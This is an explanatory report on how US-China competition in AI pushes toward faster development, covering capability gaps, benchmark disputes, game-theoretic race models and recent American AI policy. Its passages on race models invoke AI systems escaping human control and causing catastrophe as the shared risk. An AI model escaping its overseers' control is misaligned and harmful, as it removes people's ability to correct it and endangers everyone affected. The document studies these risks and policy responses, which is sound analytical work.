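# How competition between the United States and China favours faster AI development over restraint

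## What are the United States and China competing over in AI, and how far apart are they?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat leadership in the field as a matter of national power. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models. A larger group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, is some months behind. Officials, executives and journalists commonly call this contest a race, and the word matters in policy debates because it implies that whoever slows down loses.

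### The technology in brief

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Current frontier models grew out of chatbots and now also work as agents, which write code, run programs and correct their own mistakes to reach a goal. Developers train a model on vast amounts of text, code and practice tasks by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters.

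Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. In a discussion of Chinese developers, the research group Epoch AI points out that a company short of compute runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer users.

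Many of the best Chinese systems are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their parameters secret and sell access. A developer that is behind can copy some of another model's abilities by training its own model on the other's outputs, a technique called distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged Moonshot's model "somewhat distilled" but also very good.

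Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up progress by doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. In a small example from *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic's model Fable wrote a kernel, a low-level program that controls how a chip carries out a calculation, and achieved a speed-up of almost nineteen times on a public test. Faster kernels allow more training on the same chips, which makes better models. A technological lead usually shrinks as others copy the technology, but if AI systems came to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow. This possibility explains much of the urgency in talk of a race.

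### What the word "race" can mean

People use the one word for at least five contests, and the two countries stand differently in each.

American companies lead the contest to build the most capable model, which gets the most media attention. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, and put American private investment at $285.9 billion. China led in research publications and robots.

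Military uses of AI include intelligence analysis, drones, planning and cyberattack. Armies can do a good deal with models well short of the frontier, and neither government publishes enough for an outsider to rank the two. Cyberattack is a partial exception, because civilian institutes test models for it. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, the leading models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

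Adoption across the economy depends more on price and reliability than on the top score. DW reported that Chinese firms, facing American curbs on high-end chips, have focused on dozens of open models that are "good enough". Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the number of Chinese companies as a strength because any one of dozens can change what AI costs. But China's price advantage has become less secure. Artificial Analysis runs many models through the same tests and records the cost of each task. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 in early December at about $1 a task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5.

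All of this depends on chips and energy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, while the United States would keep far more chips, and more advanced ones. The forecast about chips has held up better. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's stock. China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States.

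Finally, the two countries are competing for influence over global standards, meaning whose models, chips and technical rules the rest of the world builds on. Releasing open weights helps China here, because a foreign government can customise the models and run them on its own machines.

These contests call for different policies. For instance, a limit on training the most capable models would leave a country free to compete on factories, power stations and exports. Anyone who cites "the race" to justify a policy should therefore say which contest they mean.

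### From the 2017 plan to the speed-up of 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan, with the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2022 the United States introduced its first broad export controls on AI chips for China and on the machines that make them. (Export controls are legal limits on selling goods, technology or services abroad; Washington has revised these ones repeatedly since.)

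On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 scored about 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored about 137, and its o1, released that December, scored about 143. R1 was therefore close behind, and it took relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that it used about a fifth as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-4, which was almost two years older, and about an eighth as much as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month after R1 and scored about two points higher. By Gul's account, American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value. R1 also made it harder to believe, as many people in Washington had, that a shortage of chips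 would hold Chinese developers well back.

Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year on the index from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. AI systems also took over more of the research during 2026. Huxiu reports that the share of research and development at Anthropic led by its own model, Claude, rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. At OpenAI, the work agents did each day for a single researcher rose from half a working day's labour to 5.7 days' worth. These early signs of recursive self-improvement come from the companies with the most compute.

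### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's index would be the obvious measure of the gap because it goes back to 2023, but its published comparison of the two countries stops in December 2025. At that point, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI.

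The best common measure for December 2026 is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 8 December with 65 points. American companies held the top ten places, and the highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

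The 4-point gap on this index in January can't be reliably compared with the current one, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the test. Unpublished questions now carry 60 percent of the weight and complex agent tasks 55 percent, and Chinese models do worse on both. Firmer evidence comes from the more recent scores, which show the gap widening from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month because the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

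Release dates explain part of that. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new frontier models in November, and any gap looks widest just after the leader's release. In July the timing favoured China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3, which had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* relays the argument under a headline that puts the gap at a couple of weeks. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. For publicly available models, a gap of four to nine months fits most of the evidence, and the upper half of that range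 looks likelier at the end of 2026 than it did in the summer.

### Why estimates in months disagree

The choice of tests alone can change estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models by half a year. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months on its own set of benchmarks, which included tests no developer had seen.

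CAISI's method comes from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compares the dates at which models of similar ability came out. V4's estimated ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out the previous August. V4's odds of solving a given task were roughly one-twelfth those of GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison.

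That deficit varied widely across tests. V4 scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a well-known set of science questions, but 44 percent to 78 on an unpublished test that required rewriting software in another programming language. One possible explanation, raised by the blogger gleech, is that Chinese models carry their skills over to unfamiliar tasks less well. CAISI's results for another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, also fit this explanation. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, but CAISI measured it well below an older version on a test that could not have leaked into the training data. CAISI is part of the US government, so its results call for some caution, though it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

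Percentages are even less informative, because they depend on where a scale starts. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and Stanford's AI Index had put it at 2.7 percent in the spring. The nine-point gap on Epoch's index is 6 percent of the leader's score, and the 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's index is 28 percent.

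The two leading companies are further ahead on hard professional tasks than general indices suggest. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 of these tasks, in fields including chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 19.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 16.4 percent, even though safety filters blocked some of their answers and lowered their scores. No model from any other company, Chinese or American, completed more than 10.9 percent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none, including the two leaders, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

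These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies finish models some time before selling them, and may keep a strong one for their own use. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the figures understate the American lead. Nobody outside the companies can check this, which is a problem because recursive self-improvement would run on the internal models.

People also disagree about what counts as catching up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. Whether that is parity depends on how many wins are required and which model it is compared with. Two reputable indices can also rank the same pair of models in opposite order. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*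 (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. But GPT-6 Astra had topped Epoch's index with a score of 166, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee).

Converting a gap in index points into months adds another uncertainty. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by 8 points on Epoch's index since January. At 14 points a year, that gap would be about seven months, but they counted four. When progress speeds up, the same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability. thezvi, who remarked that "the months are denser now", had a median guess of six months for Kimi K3's lag.

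These numbers are also hard to use for deciding whether the United States can risk slowing down, because part of Chinese capability comes from American sources, through routes such as distillation and smuggled chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful figure is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed, and that today's gap does not reveal it.

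### The claim to test

The claim at issue is that this rivalry pushes both states towards acceleration and away from restraint. Acceleration here means choosing to develop or deploy AI faster or with fewer limits. Restraint means any deliberate limit that one or more actors place on the pace, capability or use of AI.

Evidence that competition favours speed over restraint would include a government dropping or weakening a limit it otherwise wanted because it feared the other side's progress. If rivalry drives policy, governments should also hurry more after a shock such as R1 or Kimi K3, and feel freer to impose limits when a lead widens. Further evidence would be both governments wanting a joint limit but failing to adopt one because neither trusted the other to keep it.

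The claim that competition between the United States and China favours faster AI development over restraint would be weaker if one country adopted limits alone and kept them while the other pressed on. Evidence that companies would build just as fast for profit without a foreign competitor would also count against it, as would evidence that Beijing cares mainly about adoption and has little interest in reaching superintelligence first. Statements by officials and executives are weak evidence either way. A company that wants lighter rules, for example, has reason to mention China whether or not China affects its plans.

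## Why would rivalry lead a state to choose speed over caution?

A state that considers advanced AI dangerous can still have reason to hurry if a rival is building it too. If one country reaches a far more capable system first, its own companies collect the profits and its own armed forces get to use the system. But an AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries, as well as others that had no part in the contest. A government that speeds up therefore keeps most of the gain while its rival bears part of the risk.

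A state that slows down falls behind its rival, and much of the danger remains for as long as the rival keeps developing AI. Opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence rely on this point. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Secrecy adds to the pressure for speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that states can verify each other's nuclear arsenals, but that AI development is very hard to monitor because it takes place inside commercial cloud services. A government that slows down therefore has trouble proving it, and its rival may assume that it has not slowed down.

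### The security dilemma and two games

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose the United States builds data centres to protect its networks from cyberattack. The same compute could train models that attack Chinese networks, so China builds more too, and the United States takes this as proof that it was right to worry. A race can start this way even if neither government wants one. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) extends the idea to the way governments talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Officials who describe AGI as a struggle for survival encourage secrecy and distrust, which seem to confirm the description.

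Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this rivalry. In both, a state can cooperate by holding back or defect by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so.

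What an agreement would need depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back, so a promise is worthless without a penalty for breaking it. In a trust dilemma, a state will hold back if it is confident that its rival will too. A security dilemma is especially damaging to a trust dilemma, because one side can mistake the other's defensive step for racing and lose that confidence. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They conclude that verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

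Some heads of AI companies say they would prefer mutual restraint to racing, as players in a trust dilemma do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

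### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Leading in AI is worth 10 to a state, parity is worth 5 and trailing is worth 0. The chance of a disaster is 12 percent if one side races and 20 percent if both do, and a disaster lowers each side's payoff by D. A state's expected payoff is the value of its position minus the chance of disaster times D. If D is 20, racing alone gives 10 − 0.12 × 20 = 7.6.

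| Cost of disaster (D) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 7.6 | −2.4 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | −6 | −5 | Trust dilemma |
| 80 | 5 | 0.4 | −9.6 | −11 | Holding back is best whatever the rival does |

With D = 20, a state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (7.6 rather than 5) or races (1 rather than −2.4). Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both held back. With D = 50, a state does best by copying its rival. With D = 80, it should hold back even if its rival races.

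If its rival holds back, a state that races improves its position by 5 and adds 12 percentage points of risk, so racing is worthwhile only if D is below about 42. If the rival is already racing, joining in improves the state's position by the same 5 but adds only 8 percentage points of risk, so racing is worthwhile until D reaches 62.5. One side's racing therefore gives the other a stronger reason to race.

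Between those two values of D, the decision depends on how much a state trusts its rival to hold back. With D = 50, a state gains 1 by holding back if its rival does the same and loses 1 if its rival races, so it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely to hold back than to race. With D = 60, it should hold back even if it thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

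The dispute about racing is therefore partly about how leaders judge D. Two officials who agree on everything about China can still recommend opposite policies if one puts D at 20 and the other at 80. The probabilities matter too. An official who thinks both risks are a tenth as large would have to think the harm ten times as large before changing course. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, has sliders for entering your own estimates.

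The two governments may also estimate D differently. If one puts it at 80 and the other at 20, the first holds back and the second races. The cautious government then gets −9.6, which by its own estimate is still better than the −11 it would get by racing too. A government that puts D at 50 has a harder decision, because it should race if it believes its rival puts D at 20. It therefore needs to know what its rival believes about the danger, as well as what its rival is building.

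### The first formal model

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lack of skill by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

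If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. For two teams, halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities. The stronger team can see how close its rival is, and if the gap is small it cuts safety to stay ahead. It takes every precaution only when its lead is at least e. If the same holds for states, the leading state could be cautious without risking its lead only when that lead is large.

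The results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Full openness can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 42 percent chance of disaster with full openness and 56 percent with private knowledge.

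The enmity figure, e, measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster. A low e can describe rivals who get on well, or rivals who dislike each other but consider a disaster far worse than defeat. In the model, as in the worked example, a worse disaster therefore encourages caution. The model's main limitation is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down, watch what the others do and respond.

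### Models in which disaster does not deter

Several recent papers reach gloomier conclusions, partly because of what they assume. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model a state's security as m − ψm′, where m is its own AI capability, m′ is its rival's, and ψ, the rivalry coefficient, measures how much the rival's capability reduces that security. They also assume that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Under these assumptions, each state cuts alignment to the lowest workable level.

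The formula includes no penalty for disaster, so nothing in it could favour caution. Catalini and colleagues defend its emphasis on relative capability by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a future one. The coefficient ψ also matters less than its name suggests, because a state cannot change m′ and would therefore maximise m even if ψ were zero. And if ψ is below 1, both states score higher when both race than when both hold back, so the formula alone does not produce the prisoner's dilemma that the paper describes.

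Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of a possible disaster has no effect on a state's decision to race. In the model, the first state to deploy AGI, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains V. Otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π.

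Deployment is worth the risk only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the threshold for deploying and this higher value the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With I = 1 and π = 0.8, for example, a state deploys once V passes 1.25, but deployment is worth the risk only above 6.25 if D is 20, or above 26.25 if D is 100. (One of Tan's proofs has a sign error, but the widening gap follows from the two formulas.) Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

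The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting does not reduce the danger. In the worked example, this would be like fixing the risk at 12 percent whether one side raced or both did. If waiting does reduce the danger, by leaving time for safety research or persuading the rival to wait too, the size of the disaster matters again. Tan cites an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

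Fear of disaster can make a state go faster. If a government believes its own developers are more careful than its rival's, it can conclude that winning the race would make everyone safer. Tan calls this added reason to win the "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the harm from a disaster (D) by the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe system. If D is 100 and a government puts its own chance at 85 percent and its rival's at 80 percent, the premium is 5. Convincing leaders that AI is dangerous may therefore not slow them down unless they also doubt that they are the safer developer.

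Companies can get into a similar position without a foreign rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts the firms towards speed. If this describes the American industry, an agreement with China would leave much of the pressure to move fast in place.

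### Models in which self-interest favours restraint

Roussel and colleagues find more room for caution. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A pausing state adds no risk but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W measures how much winning matters. A catastrophe is worth −C. σ measures technological uncertainty, and when it is small, even a slight advantage almost guarantees victory.

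For two equally capable states, the formulas reduce to two thresholds. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B))/2 − 1,

and pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1)/2 − 1,

where B = 0.15/σ and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If leaders think a catastrophe would cost less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 both pause. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less attractive when speed is less likely to settle the result.

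Unequal states can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose one state's lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, with W and σ as before. At C = 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The laggard pauses only when C reaches about 3.6.

The model makes several simplifications that could change the result. It assumes that each state chooses only once and that both consider catastrophe equally bad. Either state can also win while both are "pausing", so a pause in the model is closer to very careful development than to a halt. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium at present, but they argue that rising concern about AI is creating more.

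Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let the players adjust their speed over time. They study when two firms would choose pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, and risk appears when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on λ, a single figure for the rate of disaster when both race:

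- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, the firms could settle into either racing or pacing together, as in a trust dilemma. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and stronger rivalry can too. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first limit from 0.5 to 0.25. When each firm's progress does more harm to the other, both gain less from racing together, so they give up less by pacing.

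Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm's internal models become visible only after a delay, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may survive only if the delay is short enough. This is a practical problem, because frontier companies do keep strong models to themselves for a time. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know where the safety threshold lies, which nobody knows for real AI systems. They also analyse profit-seeking firms rather than states, although they suggest in a footnote that the results may apply to the United States and China.

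*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, is mainly about trust. In it, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and neither wants to stop first. Very fast detection solves this problem because each firm can count on a quick response. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, knowing what a rival is doing can support restraint, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how capable a rival is increased the danger.

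### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each source of pressure contributes. In the paper, three companies pass through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated risk of catastrophe before a company would accept the delay.

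In a model of three competing labs, a racing lab's incentive to avoid delay amounts to 8.3 percent a month and has three sources. Discounting, the ordinary preference for getting money sooner, contributes 0.25 points. Shared hazard contributes 0.5 points, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. Competition for the commercial prize contributes the other 7.5 points. Under a common rule for all the labs, only the 0.25 points from discounting would remain. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance.

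The contest's large share comes mostly from how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 7.5 points are therefore the assumed total minus the contributions of the other two causes. The contest accounts for about 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only about 39 percent if shared hazard is removed first. Neither figure is the true share, because the two causes reinforce each other.

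Gan's model describes labs rather than states, holds safety spending fixed and leaves out foreign rivals. It is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, and the White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the labs because it audits safety without limiting speed.

### How well do the models fit the United States and China?

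Most of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. But a government is made up of agencies and politicians with different interests, and it deals with companies that have their own. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American party fighting to keep the presidency may favour short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest. The models of firms capture some of the competition inside each country, but none of the models described here combines it with the competition between the two governments. The omission matters because a government can impose a common rule on its own companies but not on its rival's.

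The payoffs are also guesses. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15 percent risk after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. No one can check such figures against past cases, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened. Small changes in the estimates can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

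Two governments may race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they are in a trust dilemma and don't trust each other, so watching what the United States and China do can't show which dilemma they face. Their behaviour would differ between the two only if conditions changed. For example, better ways of checking on each other should lead to more restraint in a trust dilemma, but would make little difference in a prisoner's dilemma unless they came with a penalty.

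The weakest assumption in this argument may be that being first brings a decisive prize. In Gan's model, arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning but does not guarantee a win, partly because customers can switch to an AI system released later. When the contest is half as decisive, the takeoff lengthens from 18 months to about 29, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Distillation also lets laggards copy part of the leader's progress.

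Suppose that in the worked example leading is worth 7 instead of 10 and trailing is worth 3 instead of 0, with everything else the same. A state should then hold back alongside a cautious rival once D, the loss from a disaster, passes about 17, and even against a racing rival once D passes 25. A loss of 50, which previously produced a trust dilemma, now makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. If recursive self-improvement made a short lead grow, it would widen the gap between leading and trailing and raise these thresholds.

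## How has competition with China shaped American AI policy?

Since January 2025, the president, congressional leaders and company executives have repeatedly argued in debates over American AI policy that China will win if the United States slows down. But the reasons officials give for their decisions may not be their actual reasons. They would probably have made several of the best-known decisions even if China had no AI industry.

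### The repeal and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump revoked together, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The order that revoked them, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy.

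Three days later Trump signed a separate order on AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required agencies to look for anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way. Trump also used the order to object to AI systems with "ideological bias". The order does not mention China.

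DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump repealed Biden's AI order, so R1 cannot have prompted the repeal. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, later cited R1 as proof that the repeal had been right. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Trump would very likely have revoked the order without any Chinese competition, since he cancelled dozens of unrelated Biden measures in the same document.

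By July 2025 the race had become the official reason for American AI policy. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the White House, has "Winning the Race" on its cover, and its first sentence describes "a race to achieve global dominance". Its three signatories, who included Sacks and Marco Rubio, compared this to the space race and argued that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

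Much of the plan concerns removing rules. The administration proposed to ask businesses which federal regulations got in their way, and to have agencies revise or repeal them. It would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden, in case they burdened AI companies. China gave the administration a more urgent reason to deregulate, which it already wanted to do. In January, Trump had issued a deregulation order covering every industry, which the plan cites as a basis for this work. The plan also contains arguments unrelated to China, such as Vice President JD Vance's warning that heavy regulation protects established companies.

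The wording may have mattered more abroad. Transformer reports that a participant at a Shanghai meeting that summer said the plan's opening made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is how a security dilemma works, although one remark isn't enough to tell how much Chinese policy changed.

### The fight over state laws

The Action Plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Trump went further in a December 2025 order printed in the Federal Register (2025), which described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and said American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

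The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose part of their remaining federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety and the states' own use of AI.

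In the order, Trump gave three more specific objections to state laws, and none depends on China. He argued that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some state laws illegally regulate activity in other states, and that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. A company that sells across the country would dislike fifty sets of rules even without foreign competitors, and the complaint about Colorado comes from an American argument over discrimination law.

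The China argument has also failed to persuade Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House sent Congress a new framework in 2026, but it was still a proposal in July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

States have meanwhile moved against the data centres that the race depends on. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro now requires developers seeking state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment. Trump has warned opponents of data centres about China, but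 these officials appear more worried about their constituents' bills.

### The companies' case

Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. He then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and holds military contracts. The advertisement read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had already told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country quickest to bring new technology into warfare wins.

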